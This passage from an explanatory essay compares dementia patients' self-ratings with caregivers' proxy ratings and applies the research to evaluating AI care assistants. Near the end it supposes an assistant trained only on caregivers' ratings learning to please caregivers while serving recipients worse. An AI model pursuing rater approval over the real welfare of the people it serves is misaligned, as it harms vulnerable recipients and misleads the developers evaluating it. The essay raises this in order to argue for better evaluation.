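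Agreement was no better on single questions. Weighted kappa was 0.26 for marriage, which counts as fair, and 0.17 or lower for the other 12 questions. For money, people with dementia and caregivers both averaged 2.5 on a four-point scale, yet kappa was 0.10. Kappa was lowest for "life as a whole", at 0.02, which is no better than chance. This is another reason not to ask a caregiver whether the assistant was helpful overall, though agreement might be closer on a question about one piece of advice than on one about a whole life.

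Many earlier studies measured agreement by correlation or the intraclass correlation (ICC), both of which Römhild and colleagues consider unsuitable. Limits of agreement are in the questionnaire's own points, so they show much more clearly how wrong a single caregiver could be. For example, Zhao and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.58, and Römhild and colleagues calculated limits of −7.3 to 13.9 for the same study.

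Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia*, compared the answers of 174 people with dementia and their informal caregivers to the five questions of the EQ-5D-5L, each with five options. The caregivers gave their own opinion of the person's health, rating it at 0.68 on average, while the people with dementia rated their own health at 0.75. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.23 for usual activities to 0.40 for pain.

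Only nine pairs (5%) gave identical answers to all five questions, but the rate could be this low even if pairs agreed more often than not on each question. If each pair had a 55% chance of matching on any one question, and the questions were independent, about 5% would match on all five.

Caregivers rated people who reported no problems as worse off than they rated themselves, and people who reported problems as better off, so no single constant could correct both errors.

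Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because when someone reports no problems, a caregiver who disagrees can only report more. But Buchholz and colleagues found that caregivers chose the middle options twice as often as the people with dementia did, especially for mobility, self-care and usual activities. They suggest the caregivers may have been unsure. If so, a caregiver's middle rating may partly mean "I don't know", which is another reason to offer that answer separately.

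### People who can't answer may differ

All these corrections come from people who could rate themselves, but researchers need them most for people who can't. Shardell and Hicks (2014), in *Statistical analysis with missing exposure data measured by proxy respondents*, describe the usual situation in research on older adults, where each participant has either a self-report or a proxy report but not both, and the data can't show why the self-reports are missing. People who don't answer because they are unhappy need a different correction from people who are just tired that day.

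The gap between a caregiver's ratings and the recipient's varies, even among recipients who can answer. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, it widened as MMSE scores fell, including among patients who scored 20 or more. A fixed correction estimated from people with an average score of 25 would therefore probably be too small for people who score 12, and nobody can check it for those who no longer answer.

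The three dementia studies in *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* show that a correction to proxy ratings based on some studies could fit another badly. In the two studies where most people completed the EQ-5D, self-ratings averaged 0.75 and 0.77, and proxy ratings averaged 0.59 and 0.62, about 0.15 lower in each study. In the third, where only about a third of the self-reports were complete, self-ratings averaged 0.82, family ratings 0.33 and staff ratings 0.52. Adding 0.15 to the family ratings would give 0.48, still far below 0.82. But the 0.82 comes only from people well enough to answer, so we can't use it to judge whether 0.48 is close to how the others would have rated themselves.

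Roydhouse and colleagues analysed survey interviews about 6,471 living patients with lung or bowel cancer. Proxies answered 1,011 of the interviews because the patients couldn't respond, so those proxies' ratings couldn't be compared with the patients' own. Proxies' ratings were 6.7 points lower for physical health and 6.0 points lower for mental health than those of patients who answered for themselves, on scales where 5 points is often treated as a meaningful difference. Earlier cancer studies that asked both the patient and the proxy had generally found small gaps.

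The patients with proxies were older and more often had incurable disease, but both gaps were still 5.8 points after Roydhouse and colleagues adjusted for factors including age, education, disease stage and other illnesses. Proxies may be too gloomy, in which case adding 5.8 points to every proxy's rating would correct for it. But these patients may instead have been sicker in ways the survey didn't record, and then the same adjustment would hide real suffering.

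Li, Harris and Lu (2015), in *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, matched 7,780 proxy reports in a US Medicare survey with self-reports from people similar to those the proxies described. The matching used 10 characteristics, including age, income and dementia. In the matched groups, 35% of proxies and 34% of self-reporters reported trouble seeing, but 54% of proxies and only 14% of self-reporters reported difficulty managing money, so it would be wrong to apply the same correction to every question.

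Li and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the proxies, but selection probably explains some of them. Before matching, the ratio for money was 8.2, so much of the original gap came from differences between the people. After matching, the next largest ratio was 3.7, for using the telephone. Someone who can't manage money or use a telephone may well struggle with a survey interview too, and so need a proxy.

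The formula for unmet needs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of 100 recipients who can't speak for themselves have an unmet need. Their caregivers notice only 50% of these needs, because the recipients no longer complain, and still raise false alarms for 30% of the others. They flag 40 people, 25 correctly and 15 wrongly. A researcher who applied the 70% sensitivity measured in recipients who can answer would estimate that 25% have an unmet need, which is half the true rate.

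### Converting proxy scores with a common scale

Smith, Hendriks and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia*, wanted to convert a caregiver's total score on DEMQOL-Proxy, which asks the caregiver to predict the answers of the person with dementia, into the total that person would have had on DEMQOL. They used questionnaires from 1,434 patients and 1,030 caregivers at 78 memory clinics in the UK.

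Their method, Rasch measurement, places people and questions along a single line. How likely someone is to report a particular worry depends on the distance between that person and that question. Smith and colleagues used the patients' answers to fix the positions of the 12 retained questions that appear in both questionnaires, and placed the other retained questions on the same line. Each total on either questionnaire then corresponds to a point on the line, and so to a total on the other. For example, a DEMQOL-Proxy total of 50 converts to a DEMQOL total of 40. The totals differ partly because DEMQOL-Proxy has 26 retained questions and DEMQOL has 23.

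The questions fitted one line well overall. Only three, about sadness, forgetting recent events and difficulty making decisions, worked differently depending on whether the patient or the carer answered. Smith and colleagues conclude that patients and carers report on the same thing, and that researchers can estimate a patient's own score when only the carer's is available.

The conclusion about estimating a person's score goes further than the evidence. Two people can report on the same thing but disagree about how much of it there is. If a daughter marks every worry one step worse than her mother would, her answers may still fit the line, only lower down, and the conversion table would turn her low total into a low estimate for her mother. The table aligns the questions, but it doesn't correct a consistent gap between a caregiver's answers and the patient's. Many of the pairs had completed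 both questionnaires, so Smith and colleagues could have compared the converted scores with the patients' own. They don't report that comparison, so readers can't tell how far off an individual estimate is likely to be.

The conversion is also untested in severe dementia, where researchers would most want to use it. Only about half of the patients later received a diagnosis of dementia, and 41% of those with a test result scored 24 or more on the MMSE or the equivalent on another test. Smith and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works in severe dementia, or at what stage it stops working. They planned to follow the same people for up to two years, which could show when the conversion starts to fail, but only while enough patients can still answer for themselves.

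The method leaves out the questions about positive emotions because they did not fit on the same scale as the others. An assistant that cheers someone up without reducing any worries might therefore not change the converted score. Smith and colleagues still advise giving both questionnaires in full whenever possible. Since DEMQOL's rules forbid filling in missing scores with proxy scores, a researcher who uses the conversion table should label each result as an estimate.

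### Trying a correction on harder cases

A researcher can at least test whether a correction still works for people with more impairment. One way is to calculate it from pairs in which the recipient scores 20 or more on the MMSE, then apply it to pairs in which the recipient scores 10 to 19 and can still answer. If the corrected ratings don't closely match the recipients' own ratings in the second group, there is little reason to trust them for people who can't answer at all. A close match would make the correction more plausible for people who can't answer, but wouldn't prove that it works for them.

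The researcher can also report results under several assumptions. Suppose 60 recipients rate an assistant at 7.5 on average, and caregivers rate it at 5.0 for another 40 who can't answer. With no correction, the overall average is 6.5. Adding the 1.6 points learned from group A to the caregivers' ratings raises it to 7.1, and if the true gap for these 40 people is 3 points, the average is 7.7. If a rival assistant scored 7.3 with recipients who all answered for themselves, the choice between the two would depend on that true gap, which nobody can measure. The developer could still compare them fairly among recipients who can answer.

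## Acting on disagreement

Correcting caregivers' ratings can bring their average closer to the recipients' average. But it doesn't help a family decide what to do when a mother says the assistant helped and her daughter says it didn't, because that depends on why they disagree.

### Four reasons for a disagreement

Suppose the mother says the assistant's reminders are clear, and her daughter says they aren't. The table gives four possible reasons and a check for each.

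| Reason | In this case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One of them is mistaken | The daughter blames the assistant for a muddled message that a neighbour left | Compare both accounts with the assistant's log |
| They saw different situations | The mother is thinking of the mornings, but her daughter visits in the late afternoon, when her mother is tired | Ask each of them when it happened, then have someone observe at both times |
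| They understood the question differently | The mother means that the voice is easy to hear, and the daughter means that her mother doesn't know what to do next | Ask both what they mean by "clear", then ask again about one particular reminder |
| They value different things | Both know that the mother has to hear each reminder three times, but only the daughter minds | List the facts they both accept and see whether they still disagree |

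Two people can seem to want different things when they are describing different events, so the researcher should establish what happened before concluding that their values differ.

De Los Reyes (2011), in *Introduction to the Special Section*, describes a model of why people disagree about a child's behaviour. They may see the child in different places, differ over how serious a problem must be before it needs treatment, or blame different causes. For example, if a mother thinks she missed a reminder because the device is too quiet, and her daughter blames dementia, they will draw different conclusions from the same event. "What do you think caused that?" is therefore a useful extra question.

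A more precise question can move two people's answers further apart. *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers trained mothers and teenagers to think of particular settings, such as parties, when they rated how much parents knew about the teenager's activities. Their answers differed more with the training than without it. Perhaps the vaguer question had hidden a real difference.

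### The Operations Triad Model

Psychologists have traditionally treated agreement between reports as a sign of truth and disagreement as a sign of error. De Los Reyes and colleagues proposed the Operations Triad Model because some disagreements reflect real differences in how a person behaves. It distinguishes three situations:

- **Converging operations:** the reports lead to the same conclusion.
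- **Diverging operations:** the reports differ because the behaviour differs, for example between home and school.
- **Compensating operations:** the reports differ because of a fault in the measurement, such as an unreliable informant or two questionnaires that ask different things.

A laboratory study of 327 children aged three to five, which De Los Reyes summarises, provides good evidence that diverging operations exist. Parents and teachers reported on the children's disruptive behaviour, and researchers observed each child with a parent and with an unfamiliar examiner. Children whom only the parent had called disruptive tended to misbehave with the parent, and those whom only the teacher had called disruptive tended to misbehave with the examiner. Children whom both had called disruptive tended to misbehave with both adults. So a parent and a teacher who disagreed could both be right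 about what they had seen.

Before collecting data, researchers using the model must predict whether the reports will agree and, if not, why. Otherwise they could find a flattering explanation for any gap afterwards. They also decide what will count as agreement. For example, in a treatment trial with ten outcome measures, they might require eight to show a benefit.

Researchers who expect a meaningful disagreement then check that each person's report is reliable and valid by itself, that both people answered equivalent questions on the same scale, and that the disagreement matches a separate measure of the behaviour, as it did in the laboratory. If any check fails, they look for an error instead. Once they find one, they may combine the reports statistically or drop an unreliable report. *German Parents and Educators of Two to Four-Year-Old Children as Informants* also allows researchers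 to exclude a group of informants whose reports are neither reliable nor valid, but a daughter's ratings don't meet that condition merely because they are lower than her mother's.

For the reminders, the researcher might predict that the daughter will report more confusion because she visits when her mother is tired. A nurse could then ask the mother to repeat a reminder in her own words at 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. on several days. If the mother manages it only in the morning, she and her daughter are both right, and the assistant should give its longer instructions before noon. If she does equally well at both times, the researcher should look for a mistake or a misunderstood question.

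De Los Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for diverging operations concerns children's outward behaviour, which, unlike a feeling of relief, observers can watch in different places. The model also came from studies of groups, and as of 2023 there were no guidelines for applying it to individual clients in mental health care. A family can use the model's reasoning, but can't calculate how reliable one daughter is from one answer.

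Another risk is finding meaning in every disagreement. *The Operations Triad Model and Youth Mental Health Assessments*, a later paper on the model, reports that when researchers used parents', teachers' and children's reports to predict another measure, the variation shared by the reports accounted for 3% or less. It concludes that more than 95% is unique to particular informants. That seems too high if the 3% is a share of all the variation in that measure, because much of the rest may be variation that no report explains. The paper also accepts that some disagreements are just random error or bias.

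### Reasons to give the recipient the last word

Whose view should count for more depends on which of the five questions is in dispute: whether the advice was correct, whether the mother understood it, whether she acted on it, whether it met her need, or how she felt about it.

The mother's feelings and preferences are her own, so evaluators should normally rely on her report of how the assistant made her feel. People do misreport their feelings. They rate their lives more highly on sunny days, and people with Parkinson's disease have given different ratings depending on whether researchers approached them as patients or as members of the public. But the daughter's moods can affect her answers too, and she is guessing how her mother felt. Errors in the mother's answers are therefore a reason to ask her again on another day rather than to use her daughter's answer.

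People also adapt to illness, which matters when judging whether a need has been met. *Misimagining the Unimaginable* reports that people often overestimate how much chronic illness or disability will affect them emotionally. A daughter who imagines having dementia herself may therefore think her mother's life is worse than it is.

Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Exploring scale recalibration in estimates of well-being*, tested whether patients only use the scale differently, so that 7 out of 10 means "good for someone as ill as I am". People with and without lung disease or diabetes rated quality of life with the disease, and they also ranked and rated a range of other unpleasant circumstances. The ranking helps because an item's place in a list doesn't depend on what someone means by "7". The researchers report that they could rule out different use of the scale as the explanation,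 although their patients did not have dementia.

A more serious objection is that a contented person may have stopped expecting help she ought to get. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* considers whether adaptation makes patients' ratings a morally doubtful basis for dividing up health resources, and finds that most arguments against using the ratings fail but several hold. It advises against relying only on patients or only on people who imagine being ill. The same caution makes sense within a family. If the mother says she is happy with one reminder a day, someone could let her try two for a week and then ask which she prefers.

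Caregivers also hold power over recipients. A daughter may control her mother's pillbox, bank account and assistant settings. If the daughter's rating also decides whether the assistant helped, her mother has no way to object. This argument for letting the mother's rating decide is strongest for her needs and feelings, because an outsider can't easily correct the daughter about those. However, the daughter could still unplug the device, and a recipient who cannot complain may need a caregiver to notice that something is wrong. A nurse or an advocate who talks to the mother in private would protect her better than a rule about whose rating counts.

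### Reasons to give weight to the caregiver

People with dementia may not notice what they can no longer do. If a mother with dementia says she manages her tablets alone but can't say which ones she takes, her daughter's view should count for more on whether her mother's need has been met. It may also count for more on whether her mother understood the advice.

A family member can dismiss any complaint by saying "she lacks insight." De Los Reyes, in *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research*, describes a study in which clinical interviewers met children and their parents. The interviewers were more likely to call children reliable when they reported more problems than their parents did, and unreliable when they reported fewer. The interviewers may have been right about some of these children, but they may also have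 treated a denial of problems as proof that the child was unreliable. A daughter who says that her mother lacks insight should therefore name a particular task she thinks her mother can't do, and her mother should have a chance to show that she can.

Recipients also forget events. This is a reason to trust the caregiver more about whether the mother acted on the advice, but about little else. Even on that question, the pillbox is usually better evidence than either person's memory, because the daughter often wasn't present. And if the mother has forgotten by Tuesday that the assistant frightened her on Monday, the fright still happened.

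The caregiver may also see a danger that the recipient doesn't, either in the advice itself or in how the mother acted on it. But caregivers can be alarmed by sound advice too, and they can justify almost any restriction in the name of safety. An adult who understands a risk may choose to accept it, for example by walking to the shop alone. The daughter's alarm is therefore a good reason to have someone qualified do a quick check. If the check confirms a danger, the next question is whether her mother understands it.

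### Rules for combining two reports

A study of many recipients needs a rule for turning two reports into a result. Researchers can count a problem if either person reports it, count it only if both do, average the two answers, or keep them separate.

The rule for combining two people's accounts can greatly change the result. In a study published in 1997, Verhulst and colleagues interviewed Dutch teenagers aged 13 to 18 and their parents separately about psychiatric symptoms. Based on the same interviews, 35.5% of the teenagers had a disorder if one person's account was enough for a diagnosis, but only 4.0% did if both accounts had to support it.

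The earlier invented example of 100 recipients, 20 of them with an unmet need, shows which errors each rule tends to produce. Suppose the recipients now answer too. Only 50% of those with an unmet need report it, but only 10% of those without one mistakenly report a need. If their errors are unrelated to the caregivers', the results are roughly as follows.

| Rule | Real needs found (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Total counted |
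|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient alone | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Caregiver alone | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Either reports it | 17 | 30 | 47 |
| Both report it | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The "either" rule misses few needs but produces many false alarms. Under the "both" rule, most reported needs are real, but it misses 13 of the 20 people who need help and lets a caregiver veto a recipient's complaint. The "both" rule also offers less protection than it seems to if both people make the same mistake, for example by trusting the same confident reply. In 2003 Kraemer and colleagues compared this problem to satellite navigation, where satellites in a line may all give the same wrong position, and finding the right one requires satellites in different parts of the sky.

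Averaging two people's ratings works when they judge the same thing and their errors are random. If each rating is typically off by 2 points and the errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by about 1.4. Averaging fails when they judge different things, such as comfort and safety. It can also hide change, because the average stays the same if a mother's rating rises by 2 points and her daughter's falls by 2.

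Keeping the reports separate preserves the disagreement, but someone still has to decide how to act on it. A developer with two results may also be tempted to publish only the more favorable one. Trials often avoid this by choosing one main measure in advance, but De Los Reyes and colleagues object that doing so treats other people's reports as error without testing whether they are.

A reasonable compromise is to keep and publish both the recipient's and the caregiver's reports, and to decide beforehand which rule for combining them applies to each action. One report of possible danger should be enough to start a check. Requiring both people to report a problem suits changes that take a lot of work and can wait, such as redesigning the assistant for everyone. Averaging suits only questions on which either person could answer for the other, which is rarely the case with recipients and caregivers.

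### The mother is pleased and the daughter is alarmed

Suppose a mother loves her AI assistant, but her daughter finds in its log that it told the mother to take two tablets at bedtime to make up for a missed one.

The daughter should first find out whether her mother took both. If she did, or nobody can tell, the daughter should call a pharmacist or doctor straight away. Under the "either" rule for danger, her mother also stops asking the assistant about medicines until a pharmacist has read exactly what it said. Her mother's satisfaction can't outweigh this, because the dispute is about whether the advice was correct, and her satisfaction is evidence of how she felt.

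The pharmacist will reject the advice, since British and Singaporean guidance both rule out doubling up on donepezil. The family should stop using the assistant for medicines, or limit it to reading out instructions that the pharmacist has approved. The mother should keep it for music, the weather and conversation if she wants to, because nobody has found a danger in those uses. Someone should explain the change to her and ask what sort of reminder she would like instead. If the daughter misread the log and the advice was sound, the family should go back to using the assistant for medicines.

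### The husband is distressed and the wife is satisfied

A man with dementia drinks too little, so his AI assistant reminds him to drink every half hour. His wife is satisfied because he now finishes his water. But he says that "the woman in the box" keeps telling him off, and he has started to leave the kitchen when the assistant speaks.

Here he and his wife may both be right, because she is judging whether he drinks and he is judging how the reminders feel. His distress is real even if the reminders get him to drink, and he may still need the water. Averaging their ratings would make the assistant look acceptable without relieving his distress.

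The family should change the reminders right away, since that takes little effort. For one week, the assistant could speak only at meals, in a different voice, and his wife could leave a full glass beside him. She should note how much he drinks and whether he still leaves the room. If he drinks enough and settles, the family can keep the new arrangement. If he drinks enough but is still upset even on days without reminders, the assistant may not be the cause. A doctor should then check for pain, infection or another cause, and should do so sooner if he changed suddenly.

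If the reminders still upset him after these changes, the family should turn them off and find another way to get him to drink. His wife's convenience is not a reason to continue. A serious medical need might justify some distress, but only if a doctor confirms the need and gentler methods have failed.

### Two caregivers disagree and the recipient can't answer

A woman with severe dementia lives in a care home, where an AI assistant talks to her about old songs. A care worker says it calms her, but her son says it agitates her and wants it removed. She can no longer answer even a simple question about it.

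The manager should first ask the son and the care worker to describe what they saw, without interpreting it, instead of averaging their ratings or automatically siding with either. The care worker reports that the woman hums and taps her fingers after breakfast. The son reports that she pulls at her sleeves and calls out on Sunday evenings. They may have seen her in different situations, so the manager predicts, as the Operations Triad Model requires, that if the time of day explains the disagreement, an observer with no stake in the result should see the same pattern.

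The observer watches the woman for three mornings and three evenings with the assistant on, and the same number with it off. The sessions with it off are needed because she may become restless every evening anyway. If she is calm with the assistant in the morning but more restless with it than without it in the evening, staff should use it only in the morning and check again after two weeks. If she is equally restless on evenings without it, the son has noticed real distress but wrongly blamed the assistant.

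Suppose instead that both caregivers watch the same session, and the care worker still thinks the tapping shows enjoyment while the son thinks it shows anxiety. The manager can ask how the woman used to act when she was happy or worried, which the son may know better. If that doesn't settle it, staff should turn the assistant off for now, because she can't ask them to stop it and they can easily try again later. That decision would be harder if the assistant did something important, such as helping her accept food.

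### Scoring an assistant on caregivers' ratings alone

A developer might train or score an assistant only on caregivers' ratings because they are easier to collect. This would probably have drawbacks, but that is an inference from research on people's reports about each other, not a finding about AI systems.

The most obvious problem with using only caregivers' ratings is that they leave out the recipient's experience. Suppose caregivers rate version A at 8 and version B at 8.3, while recipients rate them at 8 and 5. A developer who has only the caregivers' ratings will release version B. Training on those ratings could also teach the assistant to please caregivers in ways that make it worse for recipients.

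The developer would also lose the disagreement, which can contain information that neither rating does. De Los Reyes describes a study of how closely parents keep track of their children's activities. Some parents consistently claimed to do this much better than their children said they did. Two years later, those children reported more delinquent behaviour than children in families without a consistent disagreement. Neither the parents' reports nor the children's predicted this alone. A gap between caregivers' and recipients' ratings of an assistant might also predict problems, but a developer can only test this by collecting both.

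*The Needs-to-Goals Gap* (2022) argues that young people in mental health care may get worse treatment when services don't properly combine different people's reports before making decisions. Unlike a decision at a clinic, one decision about an AI assistant's training can affect thousands of recipients at once. Recipients' ratings alone wouldn't be enough either, because people can enjoy dangerous advice.

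A developer could keep the recipient's rating, the caregiver's rating and an expert's judgment of correctness separate, and hold back any new version that does clearly worse on one of them, even if caregivers prefer it.
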